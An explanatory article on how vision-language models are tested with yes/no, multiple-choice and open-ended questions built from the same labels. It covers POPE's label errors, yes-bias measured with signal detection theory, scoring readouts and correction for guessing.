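# Asking a vision-language model the same thing as a yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended question

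## One labelled answer and the three questions built from it

A vision-language model (VLM), such as GPT-4o, Gemini or Qwen-VL, takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Most recent VLMs combine two existing models, according to *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024). A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of numerical vectors, and a large language model takes in those vectors along with the words of the prompt and produces a reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

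An evaluator can test whether a VLM recognises the albatross in a photograph by asking "Is this an albatross?", by listing four birds and asking which of them is shown, or by asking "What bird is this?" without offering any answers. These are the standard question formats, called yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended. A person who knows albatrosses would answer correctly in all three, but a VLM often gets one right and another wrong on the same photograph. This is called cross-format inconsistency. *Tinted Frames* (2026) reported significant rates of it in every open-source VLM it tested.

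### Labels, and why evaluators reuse them

The questions usually start from a dataset made for another purpose. Annotators looked at each image and recorded an answer, here "albatross", which is called the ground-truth label. Despite the name, it is only what the annotators wrote down. The label set is the list of all possible labels in the dataset. CUB-200-2011, a widely used collection of 11,788 bird photographs, has a label set of 200 species. ImageNet-1k, the standard test of image classification, has 1,000 classes. MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, has 80 kinds of object, and its annotators were supposed to mark every kind that appears in a picture.

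Evaluators reuse labels mainly because new ones cost money, as Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE*. When Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set up visual question answering as a task in *VQA*, they paid online workers to write about 760,000 questions on roughly 250,000 images, then paid others for ten answers to each question. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, instead generated 1.01 million questions from 13 existing datasets by filling in templates. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) derived about a million four-option questions from four datasets in much the same way. Reuse also suits comparisons between formats, because the same label can be used to write a question in each one.

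Reusing labels from a public dataset is risky because VLMs train on enormous collections of public data, which may have included the test set. A model that has seen the albatross photograph next to its label may be recalling the label, whatever the question format. For this reason, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote all the question-answer pairs in *MME* by hand, even where they reused existing pictures.

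### The procedure

From the photograph labelled "albatross" an evaluator can build these questions:

- "Is this an albatross?" The expected answer is yes.
- "Is this a gull?" The expected answer is no.
- "What bird is this? A. gull, B. pelican, C. albatross, D. cormorant." The expected answer is C.
- "What bird is this?" The expected answer is "albatross".

The gull, the pelican and the cormorant are distractors, wrong answers that the evaluator puts in a question, normally taken from the label set. The whole construction can be written as a short algorithm.

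Building the three questions requires an image *x*, its label *y*, the set *C* of *M* labels, a rule for which labels may serve as distractors, the number of options *n* (usually four), and a question template for each format.

1. Put the labels into ordinary words and remove duplicates.
2. Make a pool of candidate distractors: take *C*, remove *y*, remove any other label known to be true of *x*, and apply the rule (for instance, "other birds only").
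3. Put *y* into the yes/no template. Record "yes" as the expected answer.
4. Draw one distractor at random from the pool and put it into the same template. Record "no".
5. Draw *n* − 1 distractors at random without repeats, add *y*, shuffle, and letter the options. Record the letter that falls to *y*.
6. Fill the open-ended template, which contains no label. Record *y*.
7. Add an instruction on how to answer, such as "Answer with yes or no."

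**Output:** four questions about one image, each with its expected answer.

Step 1 is essential for some datasets. The driving dataset nuScenes has labels like "human.pedestrian.adult", which *OODBench* (2026) had to convert by hand before they made sense as text. The templates in steps 3 to 6 are simple. In an earlier version of the same fine-grained benchmark, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used templates such as "Is the species of the {meta_class} {fine_grained_category}?", where "bird" and "albatross" would fill the gaps. Rewording a question within a format affects accuracy much less than changing the format. When Yu, Peng and colleagues replaced the original set with ten human-written templates, accuracy barely changed.

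Evaluators choose questions at random because asking every possible question would take too many prompts. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) asked a separate yes/no question for every label, which took 10 prompts per image on a dataset with 10 classes and 100 on one with 100. On CUB-200-2011 the same method would need 200 prompts per photograph, or about 2.4 million in all. Multiple-choice questions can sometimes avoid sampling. *BIOMEDICA* (2025), which recast 39 biomedical classification tasks, listed all *M* − 1 remaining classes as wrong options. With 200 species that list becomes unwieldy, so evaluators use a tiny sample of the possible questions. One photograph allows 199 different "no" questions and 1,293,699 different sets of three distractors. Some of those sets are far harder than others, so Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image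 Classifiers*, repeated their multiple-choice test several times with new option orders and new random distractors.

### What each format asks for and how evaluators score it

The readout is the rule that scores a model's output as right or wrong. It can use the words of the reply or the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. The chance level is the accuracy that random answering would reach.

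| Format | What the prompt supplies | What the model must produce | Chance level | Common readouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | The image and one candidate answer, either the label or a distractor | "Yes" or "no" | 50% | Find the word "yes" or "no" in the reply, or take the more probable of the two tokens |
| Multiple-choice, four options | The image, the label and three distractors | The letter or name of one option | 25% | Find the letter in the reply, or take the most probable letter |
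| Open-ended | The image and the question | A name that appears nowhere in the prompt | Near zero | Search the reply for the label, match it to the nearest label, or ask another language model to judge it |

Raw scores can't be compared directly across rows because the chance levels differ. A model with 60% accuracy beats guessing by ten points on yes/no questions and by 35 on four-option ones. On open-ended questions, even a guesser who knew the CUB-200-2011 label set would be right only about once in 200 tries. Evaluators can make yes/no questions harder to guess by pairing them. In MME, each image comes with one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, so random guessing gets both right only a quarter of the time.

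The 50% also depends on having as many "no" questions as "yes" questions, and people who write questions do not naturally produce that balance. In the data of Agrawal and colleagues, a program that always answered "yes" scored 70.81% on the yes/no questions. If an evaluator skipped step 4 and asked only "Is this an albatross?", the same program would score 100%, and so would a VLM with a strong yes-bias (a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the image shows).

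Papers differ in how they read a model's answer. *debiaSAE* (2024) compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or of the option letters, and took the highest, without using a written reply. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Consistency in Large Vision-Language Models*, searched the reply for an option letter and tried nothing else if they found none, because the prompt had asked for a letter. Yu and colleagues accept a reply that either matches the expected option or contains the ground-truth answer. Suppose a VLM responds to the four-option question with "The bird is an albatross." Zhang, Xiao and colleagues would mark this reply wrong because it contains no option letter, while Yu and colleagues would mark it right. At least some disagreement between formats can therefore come from the scoring alone.

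### From open questions to closed ones

Visual question answering began with open questions. In 2015, Agrawal and colleagues gave an answer full credit if at least three of ten people had written exactly the same thing. This worked tolerably well because about 89% of the human answers on real photographs were a single word. They also made a multiple-choice version of every question, with 18 options. Their best model, which could only pick from a fixed list of 1,000 common answers, scored 58.16% on the open-ended version and 63.09% on the multiple-choice version. The two scores were nearly equal on yes/no questions but differed by about ten points on questions whose answer was something other than yes, no or a number.

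Exact matching worked less well once models started to write sentences. On VQAv2, a successor to that dataset which expects answers of a word or two, GPT-4V scored 77.2 while moondream2, a model with 1.9 billion parameters, scored 79.4. Laurençon and colleagues attribute this to the small model having learned the expected style of answer from training on some VQAv2 data. Judging free descriptions was no easier. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the VLM LLaVA for captions using two instructions that meant nearly the same thing. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture was 32.7% with one instruction and 62.7% with the other.

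Their remedy was POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Fu and colleagues also chose yes/no questions that year, arguing that grading by people or GPT models could be inaccurate and subjective. *SEED-Bench* (2023) made a similar complaint and offered 19,000 multiple-choice questions. Closed questions became the norm because they are easy to score and the scores leave little room for dispute. Open-ended questions have since returned, with language models grading the answers. *LIVE* (2026) extends a yes/no benchmark with 3,000 multiple-choice and 2,909 open-ended questions, and uses the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare the open-ended answers with short reference answers.

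### The assumption that the questions test one fact

Building several questions from one label makes sense only if they all test the same fact. Zhang and colleagues wrote yes/no, multiple-choice and short free-answer questions for each of 1,000 images, and they say that each set revolves around one "knowledge point". On this view, a model either can or cannot tell that the photograph shows an albatross, and each of the four questions tests whether it can. Any conflict between its answers must therefore come from how the questions were asked.

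The assumption can fail before any model is tested, because "albatross" may not be the only correct description. "Seabird" also fits the photograph, as does "mollymawk", a name for the smaller albatrosses, and possibly "Laysan albatross". If a model answers "a seabird" to "What bird is this?", it is correct, but a search for the word "albatross" marks it wrong, while its "yes" to "Is this an albatross?" is marked correct. Kisel and colleagues try to prevent this by putting a few sample answers in the open-ended prompt to show the level of detail they want. *The LLM Bottleneck* avoids the problem by offering four options from the same level of the taxonomy.

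Pictures with several things in them cause more trouble. Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel 31,250 ImageNet images and found that 37.9% deserved more than one label from the label set and 4.3% deserved none. In 13.8% of the images, the original label was not among the correct ones. Scoring GPT-4o against the new labels raised its accuracy from 76.4% to 82.4%, though some of that gain is automatic because they count any answer as correct on the 4.3% of images without a valid label. They left out most wildlife classes that only an expert can tell apart, so the percentages should not be applied to bird photographs. I expect the errors in species labels to be different, mostly confusions between similar birds.

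The other early failure is a distractor that is also true of the image. If a gull is standing on the rock behind the albatross, "Is this a gull?" has no clear answer, and the answer to "Is there a gull in the image?" is yes. Kisel and colleagues show an ImageNet picture labelled "sunglasses" in which their annotators also found a T-shirt and a bubble, both of which are ImageNet classes. If "T-shirt" were drawn at random as a distractor, the question would have two right options, but only one would be scored as correct. ImageNet also has separate classes for "notebook computer" and "laptop". Step 2 therefore removes every label known to be true, which Kisel and colleagues could do properly only because they had relabelled the images first.

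POPE also has wrong labels, even though it takes its distractors from MSCOCO, where annotators were supposed to mark every listed object. Neuhaus and Hein checked all 500 of its images. Among the questions with the expected answer "no", the object was visible in 1.7% and its presence was debatable in another 4.3%. Examples include people behind glass, chairs hidden by a tennis player, and a teddy bear that may or may not count as a bear. Among the "yes" questions, 9.3% of the labels were wrong and 13.8% were debatable. After the corrections, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models by average score.

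The error rate among the "no" questions also depended on how POPE chose the absent object. With random choice, 1.6% of these questions were wrong or debatable, compared with 9.5% when POPE chose objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. A gull is a good distractor for an albatross because the two birds look alike and live by the sea, but their shared habitat also makes a gull more likely than a woodpecker to be in the photograph.

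## Yes/no questions and the bias towards answering yes

Li and colleagues built the POPE benchmark from MSCOCO in 2023 to measure object hallucination, a VLM's tendency to report things that are not there. All of its questions are about whether an object is in a picture. Researchers still use it. *InternVL3.5* (2025), a paper on a family of open VLMs, includes it as one of three hallucination tests, and *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) uses it to test a new remedy for hallucination, though with two models from 2023.

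### How POPE works

Before designing the test, Li and colleagues had four VLMs describe MSCOCO images and counted the objects that the models invented. Roughly half of these were among the ten most common objects in the dataset. In pictures with a dining table, more than half were among the ten objects that most often appear with dining tables. An absent object drawn at random would rarely be one that a model is tempted to report, so they made three versions of the test:

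1. Take 500 MSCOCO images with more than three annotated objects each.
2. For each image, put three annotated objects into the template "Is there a … in the image?" and record "yes" as the expected answer.
3. Put three objects that the annotators did not mark into the same template and record "no". The random version draws them from all unmarked objects. The popular version takes the three that are most frequent in the whole dataset, and the adversarial version the three that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture.
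4. Put every question to the model and look for "yes" or "no" in its reply.

For a photograph of an albatross over the sea, a question about an absent object might name a toaster in the random version, a person in the popular version and a boat in the adversarial version. Each version has 1,500 "yes" questions and 1,500 "no" questions. The "yes" questions are the same in all three, so any real difference between versions must come from the questions about absent objects.

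These were the first results, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy, random | "Yes" answers, random | Accuracy, adversarial | "Yes" answers, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3 | 96.2 | 50.7 | 98.7 |
| LLaVA | 54.4 | 95.4 | 50.8 | 99.1 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8 | 54.8 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7 | 55.2 | 74.4 | 69.0 |

Three of the five models answered "yes" to almost every question, including those about absent objects. LLaVA answered "yes" for 99.8% of the objects that were present, but that rate alone doesn't show that it could recognize them.

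This weakens one of Li and colleagues' arguments for the yes/no format. They reworded the question in four ways and found that LLaVA's F1 score stayed between 66.7 and 68.7, much steadier than a score based on its captions. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). But a program that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 66.7 under any wording, so LLaVA's steadiness is poor evidence that the test is stable for models that use the picture. Comparing answers with captions was more informative. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for all 664 objects that its own captions mentioned, and its captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects for which it answered "no". That supports its "no" answers, but it doesn't show how often the model answers "yes" for an object it would not have mentioned unprompted.

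Newer models do far better. *SHIELD* (2025) tested three successive generations of one family on the adversarial version of POPE, and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 85.3%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 85.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B 86.2%. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) reports only 82.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same questions. Small gains on POPE are therefore hard to interpret, because the two papers differ by 3.3 points on the same model, while the three generations differ by at most 0.9 points.

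### Separating sensitivity from bias

A model's accuracy on yes/no questions depends on how well it can tell a true label from a distractor and on how readily it says "yes". Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study perception and memory, gives a separate measure of each.

A "yes" from the model is a hit if the correct answer is yes and a false alarm if the correct answer is no. For a photo of an albatross, answering "yes" to "Is this an albatross?" is a hit, and answering "yes" to "Is this a gull?" is a false alarm. The hit rate *H* is the share of questions with the correct answer yes that the model answers "yes", and the false-alarm rate *F* is the same share for questions with the correct answer no. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, accuracy is the average of *H* and 1 − *F*.

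The theory assumes that each question produces some amount of evidence for "yes", a single number that varies from question to question along a bell curve. The curve for true labels lies higher than the curve for distractors. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity *d′*. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, and the criterion *c* is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. If *c* is negative, the observer leans towards "yes". *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this model for human memory, with these formulas:

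*H* = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) and *F* = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An evaluator usually knows *H* and *F* and wants the other two, so the formulas have to run backwards. With *z* as the inverse of Φ, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

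Suppose a VLM tells albatrosses from other seabirds with *d′* = 2. With no bias, it answers 84% of questions correctly, whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". If its criterion moves by 0.5 towards "yes", hits rise to 93%, but false alarms nearly double to 31% and accuracy falls to 81%. The table extends the example, with values in per cent. The last column is the chance of answering both questions in an albatross/gull pair correctly, if errors on the two are independent.

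| Criterion *c* | Hits | False alarms | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | F1 | Both of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 69.1 | 6.7 | 37.9 | 81.2 | 78.7 | 64.5 |
| 0 | 84.1 | 15.9 | 50.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 70.8 |
| −0.5 | 93.3 | 30.9 | 62.1 | 81.2 | 83.3 | 64.5 |
| −1 | 97.7 | 50.0 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 48.9 |
| −2 | 99.9 | 84.1 | 92.0 | 57.9 | 70.3 | 15.8 |

The model discriminates equally well in every row, yet its accuracy ranges from 58% to 84%. F1, which Li and colleagues chose as POPE's main score, has the further problem of penalising bias towards "no" more than bias towards "yes". A shift of 0.5 towards "yes" lowers F1 by less than one point, while the same shift towards "no" lowers it by more than five. This can change which model ranks first. Among the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, InternVL2.5-26B had the highest average F1 on the original POPE (90.1), just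 ahead of Ovis2-8B (90.0), although Ovis2-8B had the higher accuracy (90.5% against 89.5%).

The theory is useful only if changing a model's willingness to say "yes" leaves its sensitivity unchanged. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on text-only language models that had to judge whether a text was written by AI. Telling the models that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and *d′* by only 0.14. The two are therefore not fully separate, but they are separate enough for the theory to be useful, at least for text. The result also means that the criterion depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a yes-bias measured with one prompt may be larger or smaller with another.

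### Yes-bias in newer models

VLMs have mostly stopped giving the near-constant "yes" seen on POPE in 2023, but they still show the bias. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 18 open-weight models, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4, two photographs of an animal such as a zebra or a leopard and asked whether both showed the same individual. Seventeen of the models leaned towards "yes".

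Their results also show that ranking models by accuracy can put them in the wrong order. When the photographs were paired without regard to appearance, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a *d′* of 0.655 and an accuracy of 55.9%, while InternVL3.5-30B had a lower *d′*, 0.568, but a higher accuracy, 61.2%. The smaller model was slightly better at telling individuals apart, but its accuracy was more than five points lower because of its criterion.

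*NaturalBench* (2024) penalizes this kind of bias by using items with two similar photographs and two questions, where the correct answer to each question changes with the photograph. The photographs come from pairs whose captions two older vision-language models, CLIP and BLIP-2, had matched to the wrong image. ChatGPT wrote the questions, and human annotators removed the faulty ones. Of the 7,600 English questions, 5,800 are yes/no and the rest are multiple-choice.

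A model that always answers "yes" gets 50% of the yes/no questions right but scores zero on group accuracy, which requires all four answers in an item to be correct. Random guessing gets all four right about 6% of the time.

| | Accuracy on single questions | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% |
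| Humans | 97.5% | 92.1% |

The important result here is the difference between the columns. GPT-4o scores about 16 points below people on single questions and more than 50 points below them on groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 date from 2025, so the table doesn't show how well the best models of late 2026 perform.

Part of that gap comes from bias and part from failing to see the difference. To separate them, *NaturalBench* compared the probabilities of the two candidate answers and adjusted the threshold for each item until the model gave each answer twice. GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 14.4% to 49.7%. This adjustment relies on information that would not be available in use, that two of the four answers are "yes", and with it random guessing would succeed one time in six. The gains are much larger than this can explain, so in many items the model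 had ranked the right combinations of image and answer highest but failed because of its threshold.

The bias also varies a great deal between tests of the same model. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, mainly studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, another model from 2023. They used three tests in which half of the correct answers are "yes". The model said "yes" to 95.4% of the questions in Winoground, where captions differ only in word order, to 85.7% of NaturalBench's yes/no questions, and to only 42.3% of the questions in MME. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on "yes" when a rough impression of the picture is not enough to answer the question, and that a rough impression is often enough in MME.

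The bias shrank when attention in the last eight of the model's 32 layers was shifted from the opening part of the prompt to the image and the question. On NaturalBench, "yes" answers fell from 85.7% to 66.7% and accuracy rose from 60.2% to 66.0%. Those figures imply that *d′* fell from about 1.05 to 0.93, so the entire improvement came from a better criterion. The same change lowered accuracy on MME from 79.0% to 72.8%, as expected if it mainly makes the model more reluctant to say "yes".

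Other remedies improve sensitivity, though by less than readers might expect from their headline numbers. *CAST* (2026) cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's false alarms on the popular version of POPE from 274 to 120, but also lost 83 hits. Calculated from these counts, *d′* rose from 2.23 to 2.45, while the criterion moved from −0.21 (a slight bias towards "yes") to +0.18 (a slight bias towards "no").

A common explanation for yes-bias is that VLMs learn it from training questions whose answers are mostly "yes". Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, balanced the "yes" and "no" answers in a set of 30,000 training examples and found that models trained on the set had less yes-bias. The examples also paired each correct response with a wrong one that differed in only a few words, so the balancing may not explain all of the improvement.

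### How wrong labels reward saying "yes"

Wrong labels in a benchmark can favour models that are biased towards one answer. Neuhaus and Hein found that most of POPE's wrong labels are on questions labelled "yes". For example, the original annotators had recorded a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. A model that correctly says there is no motorcycle is therefore marked wrong, and a model that says "yes" to everything is marked right.

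To measure the effect, two people relabelled every question by consensus. Neuhaus and Hein then corrected the wrong labels and dropped the ambiguous questions to create RePOPE, and scored the same 17 models on it. All five models that had said "yes" to more than half of the original questions fell in the F1 ranking, and all six that had said "yes" to fewer than 45% rose. InternVL2.5-78B went from twelfth to second, as its misses fell from 254 of 1,500 objects on the original labels to an average of 78 after the correction.

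False alarms also changed, nearly doubling for most models on the random version, where absent objects are chosen at random. For InternVL2.5-26B, they rose from 60 to 111. The additional false alarms were claims to see absent objects that POPE had counted as hits because the annotators had made the same mistake. Neuhaus and Hein doubt that the random version can measure such errors reliably. On the adversarial version, false alarms fell slightly because some of the objects labelled absent were in the picture.

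*d′* is still needed when the labels are correct. On the adversarial version of RePOPE, InternVL2.5-78B had the highest F1, 93.1, and InternVL2.5-26B-MPO had the lowest, 83.5. But their hits and false alarms give a *d′* of 3.08 for the 78B model and 3.30 for the 26B model. The 3.30 is uncertain because it depends on only three misses among 1,187 objects, so it does not establish that the 26B model is better at detecting objects, but there is no sign that it is worse. Its criterion is −1.15, a bias towards yes, compared with 0.04 for the 78B model, and that difference is enough to account for the gap of nearly ten points in F1.

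### Which tokens count as "yes"

Even with correct labels, an evaluator can create a yes-bias when reading the answers. A language model's vocabulary usually has several tokens for the same word, such as "yes", "Yes", and each of these with a space in front. An evaluator who compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" has to pick the right tokens.

Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, noticed the problem when their score for LLaVA-1.5-7B was higher than several published scores. They ran the model on all 9,000 POPE questions and applied two readouts to the same outputs. The first compared only the lower-case tokens "yes" and "no" without a leading space. The second compared the most probable of four "yes" tokens with the most probable of four "no" tokens. The model always chose a capitalised token with a leading space, so the first readout compared two tokens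 that the model never produced.

| Adversarial version, same outputs | Two tokens | Eight tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 1,500) | 1,438 | 1,174 |
| False alarms (of 1,500) | 842 | 182 |
| "Yes" answers | 76.0% | 45.2% |
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 83.1% |
| F1 | 76.1 | 82.2 |
| *d′* | 1.58 | 1.95 |
| Criterion *c* | −0.94 | +0.19 |

The two-token readout counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes". This made a model that leans slightly towards "no" appear strongly biased towards "yes". Much of this error doesn't show up in F1, because the readout produced more true positives as well as more false positives. The two readouts differ by 6 points in F1 but by 13 in accuracy.

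Jayakumar and Thilak then tested four more models. When they reused LLaVA's eight token IDs on Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, which have different vocabularies, F1 fell to zero. Looking up the right tokens for each model gave F1 scores between 80 and 92 on all four. Searching the written reply for "yes" or "no" worked for three of them. With InstructBLIP, this method gave the same score as a model that always answers "yes", because the decoded text did not begin with the answer.

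No one knows how many published results have this fault. Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed six papers that report improvements for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial version. In five of them the gain was smaller than the 6.13 points that the readout alone can cause, and none of the six stated its readout. Their own run used a compressed, 4-bit version of the model, so they do not claim to know the correct score. Measured bias also varies between papers. On the popular version, the share of "yes" answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B was 43.4% for Jayakumar and Thilak with the eight-token readout, 52.1% for Chan and colleagues and 54.5% in *CAST*. To say which way this model is biased, one would first have to settle on a readout, a prompt and a numerical precision.

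### What a pair of questions adds

Asking both "Is this an albatross?" and "Is this a gull?" about the same photograph gives four possible outcomes:

- **Yes to albatross, no to gull.** The model separates the two birds, and its threshold lies between them.
- **Yes to both.** Either the model cannot tell the birds apart, or it finds "albatross" more likely but has a threshold so low that "gull" passes as well.
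- **No to both.** The same two explanations apply, with a threshold that is too high.
- **No to albatross, yes to gull.** The model has more evidence for the wrong bird.

A model that always gives the same answer can never produce the first outcome, but the pair does not show why a model said "yes" twice. The probabilities behind the answers can show why, as *NaturalBench*'s adjusted thresholds did, and asking the model to choose between the two birds would also help.

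How much a correct pair of answers shows depends on the distractor. A model may need only the fact that the bird is at sea to answer "yes" to albatross and "no" to woodpecker, but it needs details of the bill and wings to distinguish an albatross from a gull. POPE measures this effect cleanly because its "yes" questions are the same in every version. Neuhaus and Hein counted 1,439 hits for InternVL2.5-26B-MPO in each version. With the original labels, its false-alarm rate was 7.1% for random objects, 21.3% for popular ones and 33.7% for adversarial ones. Its *d′* therefore drops from 3.21 in the random version to 2.16 in the adversarial version, so sensitivity depends on both the model and the distractors.

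The criterion also changes, from −0.14 to −0.66, but this can happen even if the model's threshold for saying "yes" stays the same. The criterion, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves. Harder distractors produce more evidence for "yes", so their curve moves up, and so does the midpoint. An unchanged threshold is then further below the midpoint, which makes *c* more negative. A more negative criterion on harder questions is therefore not enough to show that yes-bias grows with difficulty. Rayeed and colleagues found more negative criteria for harder pairs of animals, and part of that shift could have the same cause. It is probably not the whole explanation, because they also made the "yes" pairs harder by choosing photographs in which the same animal looked different.

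Models can do worse than chance when distractors are chosen to mislead them. When Rayeed and colleagues paired different animals that looked very similar, 17 of the 18 models had a negative *d′*, meaning they said "yes" more often to these pairs than to pairs showing the same animal. On easy pairs of zebras, where different animals also looked different, average *d′* was 1.35. The models were judging how similar the animals looked, which gives wrong answers when similarity doesn't match identity.

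The measured benefit of a remedy can depend on the distractor in the same way. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an intervention on Qwen3-VL-8B lowered its hallucination rate by 4.4 percentage points on the adversarial version of POPE, 2.5 on the popular version and less than one on the random version.

Harder distractors do not lower every reported score. In *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was slightly more accurate on the adversarial version of POPE (82.3%) than on the random one (81.4%). The difference is 27 questions out of 3,000, and POPE has enough wrong labels among its "no" questions to matter for a difference that small.

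## Multiple-choice questions and the choice of wrong options

A multiple-choice prompt contains both the true label and the distractors. To choose "albatross" when asked "What bird is this? A. gull, B. pelican, C. albatross, D. cormorant", a VLM only needs more evidence for "albatross" than for each of the other three birds, even if that evidence wouldn't be enough for it to answer "yes" to "Is this an albatross?" A yes-bias has no effect here, but the option list can have a large effect.

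The question writer chooses the number of options, their order, the letters or numbers that mark them, the source of the wrong options (distractors), and whether to offer "none of the above". Each of these choices can change the score. As with yes/no questions, accuracy is usually lower with hard distractors, which are chosen because they are easily confused with the true label.

### Correcting for guessing

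The number of options is the easiest of these choices to allow for. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *p* of the questions and picks at random from *k* options on the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. Solving for *p* gives the correction for guessing:

*p* = (*a* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A model with 60% accuracy on four-option questions scores (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 47%, after correcting for guessing. The same accuracy on yes/no questions gives a corrected score of 20%. If a yes/no test has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, the corrected score equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

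When questions have different numbers of options (*k*), the chance level is the average of 1/*k* over all the questions. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, calculated chance levels of 12.8% to 37.3% for six video benchmarks.

Correcting for guessing can reverse a result. In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) negated the questions in MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, turning questions like "Which object is red?" into "Which object is not red?" The VLMs seemed to do better on the negated questions. But a negated question usually has several right options, so it is easier to get right by guessing. After the correction, the models did better on the original questions. On a dataset with only two options per question, where negation doesn't change the chance level, the models did better on the original questions even without the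 correction.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A model that can always rule out the pelican and the cormorant, but can't tell the albatross from the gull, would be right half the time. Its corrected score would be 33%, although it never knew the answer. The corrected score is useful for comparing tests with different chance levels, but it is not the share of answers a model knows.

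### One set of crop photographs, three kinds of question

Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, measured how much the distractors matter by changing them while keeping the images the same. They first published the study in December 2025, and the 2026 revision covers eight open-weight models. Of the 372 datasets, 220 are for image classification and supplied 9,161 photographs of crops, weeds, diseases and pests. The models answered three questions about each photograph:

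1. A multiple-choice question with distractors from the same dataset, such as other diseases of the same crop.
2. A multiple-choice question with distractors from other datasets, such as diseases of other crops.
3. An open-ended question with no list, to be answered in one sentence. An LLM judge (a language model that decides whether a free answer matches the label) marked the replies.

Each list had up to four classes, followed by "None of the above" and "I don't know". In 30% of the multiple-choice questions the true class was missing, which made "None of the above" the correct answer. "I don't know" always counted as wrong. Random choice scored about 17%.

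These are the accuracies in per cent. The last column shows the scores with distractors from other datasets after the correction for guessing, which uses their chance level of 16.9%.

| Model | Same dataset | Other datasets | No list | Other datasets, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.2 | 54.9 | 29.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.6 | 54.7 | 27.0 | 45.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 49.7 | 54.4 | 35.6 | 45.1 |
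| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.4 | 52.1 | 28.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 43.9 | 49.4 | 25.0 | 39.1 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B | 40.8 | 47.7 | 25.7 | 37.1 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 37.6 | 41.2 | 14.4 | 29.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.7-35B | 41.4 | 37.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |

Accuracy was 12.0 points (MiniCPM) to 27.7 points (Qwen3.6) lower without a list than with distractors from other datasets. Part of this drop occurs because a model that isn't given the class names has almost no chance of guessing the right one. After correcting for guessing, the drop shrinks to 18.5 points for Qwen3.6 and disappears for MiniCPM.

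The drop also depends on the grading. When Ranario and colleagues scored the open-ended answers by text similarity instead of with the judge, the scores were 4.7 to 17.4 points higher, and MiniCPM did better without a list than with one. Text similarity is more lenient because it can accept an answer that shares only one word with the label. But the judge could hardly mark any answer correct in six datasets whose classes have numbers instead of names. The results are convincing evidence that most of the models do worse without a list, but not of exactly how much worse.

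Distractors from the same dataset lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 7.6 points in seven of the eight models, while MiniCPM scored 4.0 points higher with them. More than half of the drop came from questions where the true class was missing, so it was not simply an effect of similar-looking options. When the true class was listed, same-dataset distractors lowered accuracy by at most 4.3 points in the seven models, and Ministral did slightly better with them.

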